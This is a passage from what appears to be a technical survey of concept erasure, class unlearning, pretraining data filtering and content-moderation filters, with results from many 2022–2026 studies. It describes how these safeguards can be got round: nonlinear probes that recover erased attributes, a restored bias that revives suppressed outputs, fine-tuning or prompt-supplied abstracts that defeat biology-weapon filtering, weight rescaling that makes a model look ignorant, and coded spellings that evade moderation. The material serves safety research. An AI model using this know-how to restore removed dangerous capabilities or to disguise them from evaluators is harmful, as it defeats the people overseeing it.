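LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, and only on the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested both limits on photographs of celebrities' faces, using four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes. They report the AUC (also written AUROC), where 0.5 is guessing. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new faces, a linear probe scored between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, but a small neural network could still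 recover the erased attribute, scoring between 0.863 and 0.903.

The small linear leak comes from estimating the direction on limited data. Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, worked out how large it is when the noise is equal in every direction. They considered pairs of measurements that differ only in the category, and asked how much of the squared distance between the two groups survives on new data after the best edit that deletes one direction. The share is approximately:

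```
share left ≈ d / (d + κ)
```

In this formula, d is the number of dimensions and κ is the total strength of the signal in the fitting data relative to the noise. With 64 dimensions and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 per pair, a developer needs 63 pairs to halve the distance and 190 to cut it to a quarter. Detecting the difference takes far less data than removing it. With d = 256 and κ = 128, a statistical test detects the difference 99.9% of the time, yet the best one-direction edit leaves about two thirds of it.

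Extra measurements also help less if they come from the same people. In recordings of sleepers who wore two devices at once, using 128 segments from one person still left about 0.7 of the difference between the devices. Aimoldin and colleagues found that adding people kept reducing the difference.

### Four innocent labels

A classifier on top of an erased representation can also recover the category, even if each of its scores is linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, showed this with a representation of two numbers. The points form four clusters, one in each quadrant, and the banned category is true in two opposite quadrants. Suppose, for example, that the inputs are photos of shops. The first number is positive by day and negative at night, the second is positive if the shop is open, and the banned category is "shop keeping ordinary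 hours".

| Cluster | Position | Banned category |
|---|---|---|
| Open by day | (1, 1) | True |
| Open at night | (−1, 1) | False |
| Closed at night | (−1, −1) | True |
| Closed by day | (1, −1) | False |

If the clusters are the same size, the "true" photos average (0, 0) and so do the "false" ones. The covariance between the coordinates and the label is already zero, so LEACE would change nothing. A linear probe for ordinary hours has weights of zero and gives every photo a probability of one half.

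Now a developer trains a classifier with one label per cluster. None of the labels mentions ordinary hours. Let each label's row of weights be its cluster's position multiplied by a number α. A photo of a shop open by day then gets these scores:

```
open by day: 2α    open at night: 0    closed at night: −2α    closed by day: 0
```

The correct label has a probability of 78% with α = 1 and more than 99.9% with α = 5. A user who reads "open by day" or "closed at night" knows that the banned category applies, and the other two labels mean that it doesn't. Although the scores are linear, choosing the highest one is a nonlinear step, which is enough to undo the erasure.

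Ravfogel and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose flat boundaries divide the space into regions, and all points in a region have the same value for the banned category. Then some linear classifier with one label per region predicts labels that reveal the banned category almost completely, however well the representation guards against a direct linear probe.

A linear classifier with two labels can leak only limited information about the banned category, because its label shows which side of a flat boundary a point is on. Someone guessing the category from the label can answer "true" on one side and "false" on the other, or give the same answer on both. Each of these rules is itself a linear classifier of the banned category, so the labels can't reveal more about it than a linear classifier could extract directly from the representation. The proof covers classifiers that output only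 two possible probabilities, one for each side.

This restriction matters because some boundaries can still beat chance when the averages are equal. In the shop example, a boundary can cut off the top right corner, labelling it "open by day" and the rest "anything else". Guessing "true" for the first label and "false" for the second is right for three of the four clusters. Ordinary probe training misses that boundary because it minimises the loss, not the number of mistakes. A developer who wants the two-label protection therefore has to check the accuracy of linear classifiers as well as their loss.

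In practice, the risk of revealing gender depends on who chooses the classifier's labels. Ravfogel and colleagues used an earlier linear method to erase gender from BERT's representations of the biographies. Classifiers that then sorted people into two ordinary professions revealed little about gender. But when the researchers trained a classifier's labels to reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover it almost perfectly. Those labels did not stand for professions, and someone with enough gender-labelled examples to train them could instead train a small neural network to recover gender.

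The same problem affects methods that remove a whole class by deleting its direction. In the earlier three-class example of neural collapse, the class means were gorilla (0, 1), chimpanzee (−0.87, −0.5) and dog (0.87, −0.5). Deleting the gorilla direction moves them to (0, 0), (−0.87, 0) and (0.87, 0). The gorilla mean is now exactly halfway between the other two, and with equal numbers of each class, a yes/no linear probe for "gorilla" learns nothing. A probe with a row for each class can still identify the gorillas. Its gorilla row can be all zeros with a constant of 0.4, which gives the highest score whenever the chimpanzee and dog rows both score below 0.4.

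POUR, one of the unlearning methods that Yong and colleagues tested, builds on this geometry. This may partly explain why a probe recognised the forgotten class more easily in networks unlearned with POUR-D, a version of the method, than in networks that had never seen the class. The method in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* removes class-specific directions at several layers, so that later layers have less to rebuild the class from.

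### When a permitted label gives the category back

In the shop example, someone who knows that a photo was taken in the daytime needs only the second number to tell whether the shop is keeping ordinary hours. He et al. call this conditional leakage. They prove that when the permitted label and the banned attribute are associated, linear erasure can avoid this leakage only by also destroying the linear signal for the permitted label.

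Their main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the banned attribute is a chest tube, which shows that the patient has already been treated. A pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones. Images with a tube then average 0.88 and images without one average 0.11. Erasure requires these two averages to be equal. If sick and healthy patients are to stay equally far apart in both groups, the only way is to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77:

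| | Healthy | Pneumothorax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Tube | −0.77 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The average scores now match, but among patients with the same diagnosis the score can still be used to tell who has a tube. The score is also less useful for its permitted task, because a treated pneumothorax scores 0.23, which is close to the score for a healthy lung.

The real X-rays show the same pattern. He et al. compared LEACE with their variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis and preserves whatever the diagnosis itself reveals. All figures are AUCs on new patients.

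| Task | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detect a tube from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUC of 0.886. The last row shows that the LEACE representations reveal information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, which an auditor might miss because the attack on them reaches an AUC of only 0.804. Within each diagnosis, TC-LEACE hides the tube about as well as LEACE does, and it reduces the linear probe's performance only a quarter as much. Its advantage was small on the face attributes, most of which were only weakly associated.

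Another published defence subtracts from each image's representation the average difference that the protected attribute makes. On these X-rays, it made tubes easier to detect. A small neural network given the diagnosis did better than it had on the original representations, by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the encoder. Conditional leakage may also explain why the gender gap within professions returned in the biographies once someone trained a new classifier.

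### When two categories share a direction

Erasing a direction can also damage a category that the developer wants to keep. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough to trace completely. It compresses 16 features into four numbers, then reconstructs them. Each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. Only four directions can all be perpendicular to one another in a four-dimensional space, so the features overlap. The researchers placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions, then tried to erase B.

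The table gives averages over 30 networks. The error on A is the average squared difference between A's true strength and the network's reconstruction.

| Intervention | AUC for detecting B from its output | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train only B's output to stay near zero | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both edits to the representation stopped the network from detecting B and more than doubled the error on A. Silencing B's output did not increase the error on A but left the representation unchanged, much like the output-layer suppression in image classifiers.

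If the two directions overlap without being exactly opposite, a linear edit can remove B and keep A intact, at the price of stretching the space somewhere else. Where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions, the edit must make some representations longer by a factor of at least:

```
1 / √(1 − ρ²)

ρ = −0.5:    1.15
ρ = −0.9:    2.3
ρ = −0.99:   7.1
ρ = −1:      impossible
```

Any noise along the stretched direction grows by the same factor.

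Restoring a single value partly recovered the suppressed output. The network computes a score for B, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs zero if the total is negative. After suppression the total was almost always negative, but B's presence still raised the score. In a larger set of 100 networks, Samanta and colleagues put back the one bias value they had saved before suppression, and the AUC for detecting B rose from 0.505 to 0.815. With a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the network found only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

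A larger output doesn't always mean that a feature has been recovered. When the researchers instead took the absolute value of the suppressed total, the output for B grew, but the AUC fell to 0.159 because the network now responded more strongly to inputs containing A.

The recovery depended on the encoder, the earlier layer that computes the four numbers, staying fixed during suppression. Restoring the bias gave an AUC of 0.820 when the researchers froze the encoder, but only 0.501 when they trained it at the same speed as the rest of the network. In the second case, B's contribution to the representation had shrunk from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023.

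Most of that shrinkage didn't require training B's own output. In a further experiment, the researchers trained only the 15 other outputs, and B's contribution still fell to 0.0025. When they kept B out of the inputs, its contribution stayed at exactly 0.2. B was unrelated to the other features, so its contribution only added error to their reconstruction, and training reduced that error by shrinking the contribution.

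Even then, the representation held some information about B. A linear probe scored 0.511, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.722, down from 0.931. The remaining signal was fragile, since adding random noise equal to a tenth of the representation's original typical size cut the flexible probe's score to 0.502.

These results come from a small network on artificial data, with A and B placed on one axis, which made recovery easier. In networks that learned their own encoder, suppression with the encoder frozen lowered the AUC from 0.795 to 0.540, and restoring the bias raised it only to 0.658. The attack also requires a bias value saved from the earlier network, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

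### Erasing against stronger probes

To stop a neural network from detecting a category, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of representations the same for members and non-members, not just the average. LEOPARD, introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), aims to do this with a plain projection, choosing which directions to delete so as to minimise a statistical measure of the distance between the two distributions. The developer chooses how many directions to keep, and so how much other information to lose. The match is approximate and can leave a small difference in averages, so one version applies a form of LEACE first.

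*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) trains a neural network to detect the category, moves each representation in the direction that most weakens the detection, and repeats this with newly trained detectors. It moves representations only in directions in which nearby natural representations already vary, which should preserve other information. Its strongest version, MANCE++, first equalises the two groups' averages with LEACE and removes the largest difference in how the groups spread.

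Avitan and colleagues compared the methods by erasing gender, safety or sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) from 13 language models. After each edit, they trained a new two-layer neural network to detect the erased category. The table gives that network's average accuracy in percentage points above always guessing the more common answer. The results are grouped by how much the edit was allowed to reduce accuracy on a permitted task, such as identifying a person's profession. The brackets show in how many of the 39 combinations of model and category each method stayed within the limit, and the averages cover only those.

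| Method | What it removes | Permitted task loses at most 1 point | Permitted task loses at most 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Difference in averages | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | Directions that a series of linear probes finds | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) |
| IGBP | Signals that a series of nonlinear probes finds | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) |
| Obliviator | Statistical dependence, including nonlinear patterns | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
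| MANCE++ | Differences in averages and spread, then signals that neural networks find | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

The ranking is clear, but the exact figures probably make the methods that work in steps look better than they are. For each limit, the researchers reported the step with the least leakage, apparently chosen on the same test data. The paper's results for Obliviator are also inconsistent, since another table shows it within the limits on only 13 of the 39 combinations.

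Erasure was hardest when the category was strongly correlated with the permitted task, as gender is with profession. In that case, with a limit of 1 point, MANCE++ reduced the detector to guessing for only 3 of the 13 models. With a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ did so for 12 models and Obliviator for none. Even when one kind of probe is reduced to guessing, another kind might still find the category. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could hold the category in a form as hard to decode as an encrypted message.

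Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (October 2026) proposed a different way to protect the permitted information in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. An encoder turns the original representation into an erased one, and a decoder has to rebuild the original from the erased version and the category's true value. Since the decoder receives the category separately, the erased version doesn't need to contain it. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the erased representation and the category.

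On the biographies, erasure reduced a probe's accuracy on gender to about 56%, close to guessing, while the erased representations still gave about 74% accuracy on profession. Obliviator kept about 56% accuracy on profession, or 61% when it used the profession labels during erasure. The results varied with the language model: on LLaMA representations, accuracy on profession was about 81%, but the probe still predicted gender correctly 63% of the time.

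Simai and colleagues also prove that if the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the erased representation is fully independent of the category, no predictor can recover the category from that representation, and nothing else is lost. The proof assumes that the category is independent of everything worth keeping, but gender and profession are not independent. The argument that He and colleagues made for chest tubes implies that if an erased biography still reveals the profession but is independent of gender, a reader who already knows the profession can learn something about gender from it.

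## Training without the category, and what its recovery proves

Unlearning and erasure both start with a network that has already learned the banned category. A developer who can afford it can instead train a new network from scratch on data that leaves the category out. No gorilla picture has affected this network's weights, so researchers usually treat it as the standard that an unlearning method should match. Even so, it can still have much of the ability that the developer wanted to remove.

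### Recognising a class the network never saw

As a control in their study of unlearning, Gao and colleagues trained networks with one or more classes left out of the data. They then froze each network and fitted a linear probe on labelled pictures of every class, including the missing ones. The table shows how often the probe named the missing classes correctly, next to the figure for a probe on the original network, which had trained on every class. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

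| Image collection | Classes left out | Probe on the original network | Probe on the network trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.02% | 77.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 94.00% | 67.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 75.00% | 85.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.90% | 60.94% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 60.80% | 46.40% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 66.08% | 30.36% |

On CIFAR-10, a probe identified more than three quarters of the pictures of a class that was absent from the network's training data. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transfer, in which features learned for some classes are useful for others. For example, features learned for deer and dogs also help a probe pick out horses.

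The probe is less accurate on a missing class when similar classes are missing too. For the ten-class test on CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues removed two whole groups of similar classes at a time, and the probe's accuracy on those classes was 15 points lower than with the original network.

The strangest figure is the 85.20% on CIFAR-100, where the probe did better on a class the network had never seen than on one it had. The sample is small (five classes, with 100 test pictures each), but neural collapse may also explain the result. It draws a network's training pictures into tight clusters, while pictures of an unfamiliar class are more scattered. A probe fitted on both could learn to give the new label to anything outside the clusters, including some test pictures of the old classes. That would raise its score on the missing class and lower it on the others. The other figures fit this guess.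 On CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy on the remaining nine classes was 90.49% on the retrained network and 94.02% on the original. On CIFAR-100, it was only 0.44 points lower on the retrained network, but over 99 classes that is about 44 test pictures, compared with a gain of about ten on the missing class.

The earlier probe results look different when compared with this control, a network retrained without the class. On CIFAR-10, the probe scored 92.57% after SalUn, 15 points above the control, which suggests that SalUn left some information about the class in the network. After SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD, it scored below the control. On CIFAR-100, even SalUn's score of 77.80% was below the control.

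### What a successful probe proves

Gao and colleagues trained their probe on thousands of labelled pictures of the missing class. The probe may therefore have learned the class from those pictures, using only general-purpose features from the network. Dehghani and colleagues make this objection to all tests that use labelled examples of the forgotten class. They say these tests may build a new region for the class even when little of the old structure remains.

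Language-model researchers had the same argument earlier, and *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises it. Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe's accuracy reflects both what the representation contains and what the probe can learn. Others pointed out that a flexible enough probe can recover any property that can be computed from the input. For example, a photo of a gorilla contains everything needed to recognise the gorilla, so if a network passed the pixels through unchanged, a large enough probe would find gorillas in its representation, and the probe's success would prove nothing about the network.

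A probe can also succeed by detecting a feature that merely accompanies the category. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this can happen even when the category's own features separate the examples perfectly. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. Ordinary training of a linear probe tends to produce such a boundary if it runs long enough.

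Here is an invented example. Each representation has two numbers, one for how ape-like the animal looks and one for how much forest is in the picture:

```
gorilla in a forest          ( 1,  1)
gorilla in a zoo             ( 3, −1)
other animal in a field      (−1, −1)
other animal in a forest     (−3,  1)
```

A probe that uses only the first number gets all four right, and its nearest examples are 1 from the boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers also gets all four right, and every example is 1.41 from its boundary. Training therefore leads to the second probe, which gives the forest as much weight as the animal and so labels an empty forest at (−1, 2) a gorilla. This happens even if the forest doesn't predict gorillas in general, as long as it agrees with the label for the examples closest to the first probe's boundary, which here are the gorilla in the forest and the animal in the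 field.

Later work suggests that the problem is common. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts without using examples of the concept itself. These probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. A probe's accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that it has found the concept it was named after.

### Telling a kept ability from a quickly learned one

The control a developer needs depends on the purpose of the ban. If the aim is to remove the influence of certain pictures, for example because someone withdrew consent, a network trained without them meets that aim by definition, and a probe that finds the class in it detects only transfer from other pictures. If the aim is to stop people from using the network to recognise gorillas, transfer can still make that possible, so the retrained network may fail too.

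One control is to run the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) did this for a language model, using 164 contrasts. The probe's median accuracy on the untrained model was 0.65 or 0.80, depending on which of the model's internal numbers it read, and 0.50 when the labels were shuffled. Training raised the median to 0.998 by the first checkpoint. It then stayed at 0.999 until the end of training, while other measurements of the same model continued to change. A probe that is nearly always right can't show whether a model holds a category more or less firmly than before.

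Using fewer labelled examples makes the test more sensitive, because a probe fitted on a few pictures has to rely more on structure already in the network. But it doesn't rule out transfer. When Yong and colleagues trained networks further on five pictures, seven of the ten that had never seen the class could then recognise it, though they became much worse at recognising the other classes.

Relearning speed is more informative than recovery alone. In the same test, networks relearned the class in fewer passes after SSD and POUR-D. Dehghani and colleagues score how well an unlearned network recovers the class while keeping the others, then subtract the score of a network retrained without that class. Only a positive difference counts as evidence that the unlearned network kept some information about the class.

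A stricter test trains the network further on unrelated data, which gives it no information about the category. If the ability returns, it must have been there already. Dehghani and colleagues cite work by Siddiqui and colleagues in which image classifiers, after training only on the remaining data, recovered examples they had supposedly forgotten.

All the comparisons with a retrained network assume that it resembles the original minus the banned data, which is not always true. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, constructed a case in which deleting a tiny part of the data makes retraining learn a feature that the original network never had. Every example contains an easy clue to the label. There is also a harder clue, which is right in the main group of examples and reversed in a small one. If the small group is 1% of the data, the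 sum looks like this:

```
main group:    99% of the data × strength  0.01  =   0.0099
small group:    1% of the data × strength −0.99  =  −0.0099
```

The two contributions cancel, so a network trained on all the data learns only the easy clue. When the small group is left out of training, the harder clue becomes useful, and the retrained network relies mostly on it.

Dolgova and colleagues also tested real networks after removing 20% of the pictures in CIFAR-100, spread differently from the class removals above. They froze each network and trained a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The network retrained without those pictures reached 90.29% accuracy and the original 89.71%, but SalUn reduced accuracy to 80.40% and random-label training to 75.46%. Those two methods had damaged features unrelated to the deleted pictures, so a low probe score after unlearning can reflect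 general damage. This may be why some methods scored below the network that had never seen the class.

### Filtering what a language model reads

Filtering a language model's pretraining data, the text from which it first learns, is the equivalent of leaving out a class. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about areas of biology that could help someone develop a weapon. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. A weaker filter sent some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier and kept those it classified as harmless.

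They tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions, but choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version, and showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge.

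Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep biology intact. They tested filtering out whole documents and filtering out individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. After document filtering, it did as well as one trained with about one 30th. The gap grew with the size of the model. When asked a medical question, the token-filtered models still used medical words but almost never correctly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

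Rathi and Radford then tested whether these models could still recognise medicine as a category. A linear probe separated medical tokens from the rest almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and in larger models the difference nearly disappeared. But a probe on the filtered models did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the probe was separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. This would also explain the high score on the missing CIFAR-100 class, and why Dehghani and colleagues could restore a class using random points. A model can pick out a banned category by its unfamiliarity, provided nothing else is equally unfamiliar.

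This coarse recognition can be useful. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained on data with whole documents filtered out refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

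A filter can also miss scattered traces of a subject. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019. Some of the documents contained a French phrase or quotation, and the model picked up basic French from them. A filter that judges whole documents would have to throw away a lot of English to catch those fragments, which is one reason to filter individual tokens instead. They also note that some text improves a capability without containing the relevant knowledge. But the French example is only weak evidence that a model can work out a banned fact from hints, because the fragments were themselves French. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cost, filtering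 errors and damage to data quality as further obstacles to filtering.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data with toxic text removed did not consistently resist tampering better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, while toxicity needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from ordinary text. A ban on "insults" may therefore be harder to enforce by filtering than a ban on a scientific subject.

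### How quickly the knowledge comes back

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models further on text about the banned subject, to see how soon the knowledge returned. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text was a better test of what the models had kept. Further training on Wikipedia text, which taught the models nothing about the banned subject, quickly undid a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted text. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking had therefore suppressed knowledge that the filtered models didn't have.

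The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. But someone can still teach it, and this can take little training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how many tokens of medical text a filtered model needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared filtering alone with filtering followed by RMU, an unlearning method, and with their own method, DETER. DETER also filters out the medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps it uses some of them for one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

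| Model size, in parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

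The largest model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens. After document filtering, about five millionths of that amount was enough to close the gap. This may not contradict the durability that O'Brien and colleagues found, because the two results rest on different measures. A model can quickly improve its predictions of medical text by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, without learning enough facts to answer questions.

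A model trained with DETER needed 20 times as much text to regain the ability as one trained on filtered documents, and it lost little general ability, although it had processed medical documents throughout its training. DETER is therefore worse than filtering at removing the data's influence but much better at making the ability hard to regain. A network that never saw a category can be easier to teach that category than one that did.

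Relearning speed also depends on things other than knowledge. Suppose a simple network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. It gives the same output with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But one training step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second network learns about 50 times as fast.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of rescaling to the models from *Deep Ignorance*, which left each model's answers unchanged. They then trained the models for 293 steps on questions about the banned subject and tested them on those questions and on new ones, averaging the results over three runs.

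| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The unfiltered model had been trained on all the material about the subject, yet after rescaling it relearned more slowly than the filtered one. A developer could use rescaling to make a model look ignorant. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no protection once the scaling is taken into account, but their results don't fully support this. On new questions, the filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one after rescaling, though three runs are too few to be sure of a gap that size. Their test was also much shorter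 than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

They also describe a network whose last representation is the same for every input, so no probe could find a category in it. But if the features below that layer are intact, a single training step can bring the category back. We can therefore infer little about relearning from complete erasure in only one layer, even though complete erasure is stronger than the linear guarantee that LEACE gives.

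### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Someone who already has the filtered information can get round the filter by putting it in the prompt, without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial for one with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts about the subject from the training data, but the models had still learned from the remaining text how to read and reason.

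Searching for Wordle pictures by description worked for the same reason. A model that has never seen a category's name or examples can still apply a definition of it if the definition uses concepts the model has learned.

Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining circuit breaking with filtering. None of their models held up when they were both trained further on the subject and given the abstract in the prompt.

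How much this matters depends on who has the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. They also suggest that a company running a model on its own servers could use the effect by training the model without the sensitive knowledge, keeping that knowledge in a separate database, and letting the model consult it only for trusted users.

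## Content filters: what happens when a moderation category is banned or removed

Operators of content filters often change which categories they forbid. A service may drop cannabis from the list after a change in the law, and a gaming site may decide to allow insults. An operator can also add a topic, such as the promotion of eating disorders, and block whatever mentions it. The effect of a change depends on where the filter stores the category. A word list stores it as entries, a trained classifier as weights, and a guard model partly as text that the operator can edit.

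### One message through three filters

Suppose a service that has banned all talk of drugs decides to allow it. The example message is "Anyone nearby selling home-grown weed?" (the messages and scores here are invented).

A word list is the simplest filter. The program blocks a message if any of its words is on the list. Once the operator deletes "weed", "cannabis" and "marijuana", a message containing them passes unless another list blocks it, such as a list against unlicensed trade that contains "selling". The edit takes effect immediately and its results are easy to predict. It also lets through some innocent messages that the old list would have blocked, such as "How do I weed a vegetable bed?"

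A classifier with fixed categories has one output per category, and the service blocks a post if any output passes a threshold, here 0.5. Some tools also have a general output for harmful content, which developers train on every post that broke a rule.

| Output | "Anyone nearby selling home-grown weed?" | "My uncle's home-grown weed helps him sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal sales | 0.64 | 0.21 |
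| Violence | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Harmful in general | 0.90 | 0.71 |

If the operator discards the "drugs" score and the tool has no general output, the message about the uncle passes, but the filter still blocks the first message under "illegal sales". That may be the right result if selling home-grown cannabis is still illegal. If the tool does have a general output, it blocks both messages, and the service can't name a category when the second user complains. The weights of the general output still encode the old ban on drugs, and only new training can change them.

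Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPE* that classifiers of this kind cannot adopt a new policy without retraining. They also cite research in which moderation classifiers of similar accuracy labelled the same post differently because of small choices during development. Two versions of one filter could therefore treat the same message differently after the same edit.

A guard model is usually a language model that receives the policy along with the message:

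1. The operator writes a numbered list of forbidden categories, with a description of each.
2. The program puts the list, the message and an instruction into one prompt.
3. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the categories that the message violates.

To allow talk of drugs, the operator deletes the paragraph that describes the drug category. A message about drugs may then pass, or the model may place it under a remaining category such as criminal activity. The model may also keep answering "unsafe" because its training tied words like "weed" to that answer, and then pick the remaining category number that fits best.

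### Word lists and renamed topics

The main weakness of word lists is that users can get around them by changing the spelling. In 2012, after press reports on blogs that promoted eating disorders, Instagram stopped returning results for some hashtags used by pro-eating-disorder communities and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that these communities had adopted altered spellings of the moderated tags, and that the spellings grew more complex over time.

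Posts under the altered tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community of people with eating disorders, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). The announcement's full headline includes the claim that banning words makes things worse, but this comparison can't show that, because the people who moved to new tags may have been the most unwell to begin with. Chancellor, one of the researchers, suggested keeping the tags searchable, adding links to help organisations on the results page, and having the search box suggest terms related to recovery.

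If moderators add the new spellings to the list, users can adapt again. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later stopped using hashtags or any other textual clue to mark their posts. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes the same progression in short videos, from banned terms to coded ones and then to images and sounds that only insiders recognise. A text filter can't detect those signals, and their meaning changes so quickly that a classifier trained on last year's videos may miss this year's.

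Coded vocabulary has a cost for the people who use it, because outsiders stop understanding it too. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) treats this as a trade-off. The further a message moves from ordinary language, the harder it is for a classifier to detect and for a reader to follow. The paper marks the point at which most people in the intended audience can no longer follow most of the conversation. An invented example shows how the trade-off works:

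```
effective reach = (1 − chance that the filter catches it) × share of readers who understand it

ordinary wording     (1 − 0.95) × 1.00  =   5%
light disguise       (1 − 0.60) × 0.95  =  38%
moderate disguise    (1 − 0.30) × 0.75  =  53%
heavy disguise       (1 − 0.05) × 0.20  =  19%
```

If the operator updates the filter to catch 90% of the lightly disguised messages and 70% of the moderately disguised ones, their reach falls to about 10% and 23%. People can still evade the ban, but the best disguise now reaches fewer than half as many readers as before. This is another reason not to judge a ban only by whether some people evade it.

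There is some evidence that weak moderation does harm in these communities. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. Users on all three expressed concern and looked for support, but on platforms with weaker moderation, such as Twitter/X, echo chambers formed that amplified pro-anorexia content. The platforms differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of moderation.

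### Teaching a guard model to ignore a missing category

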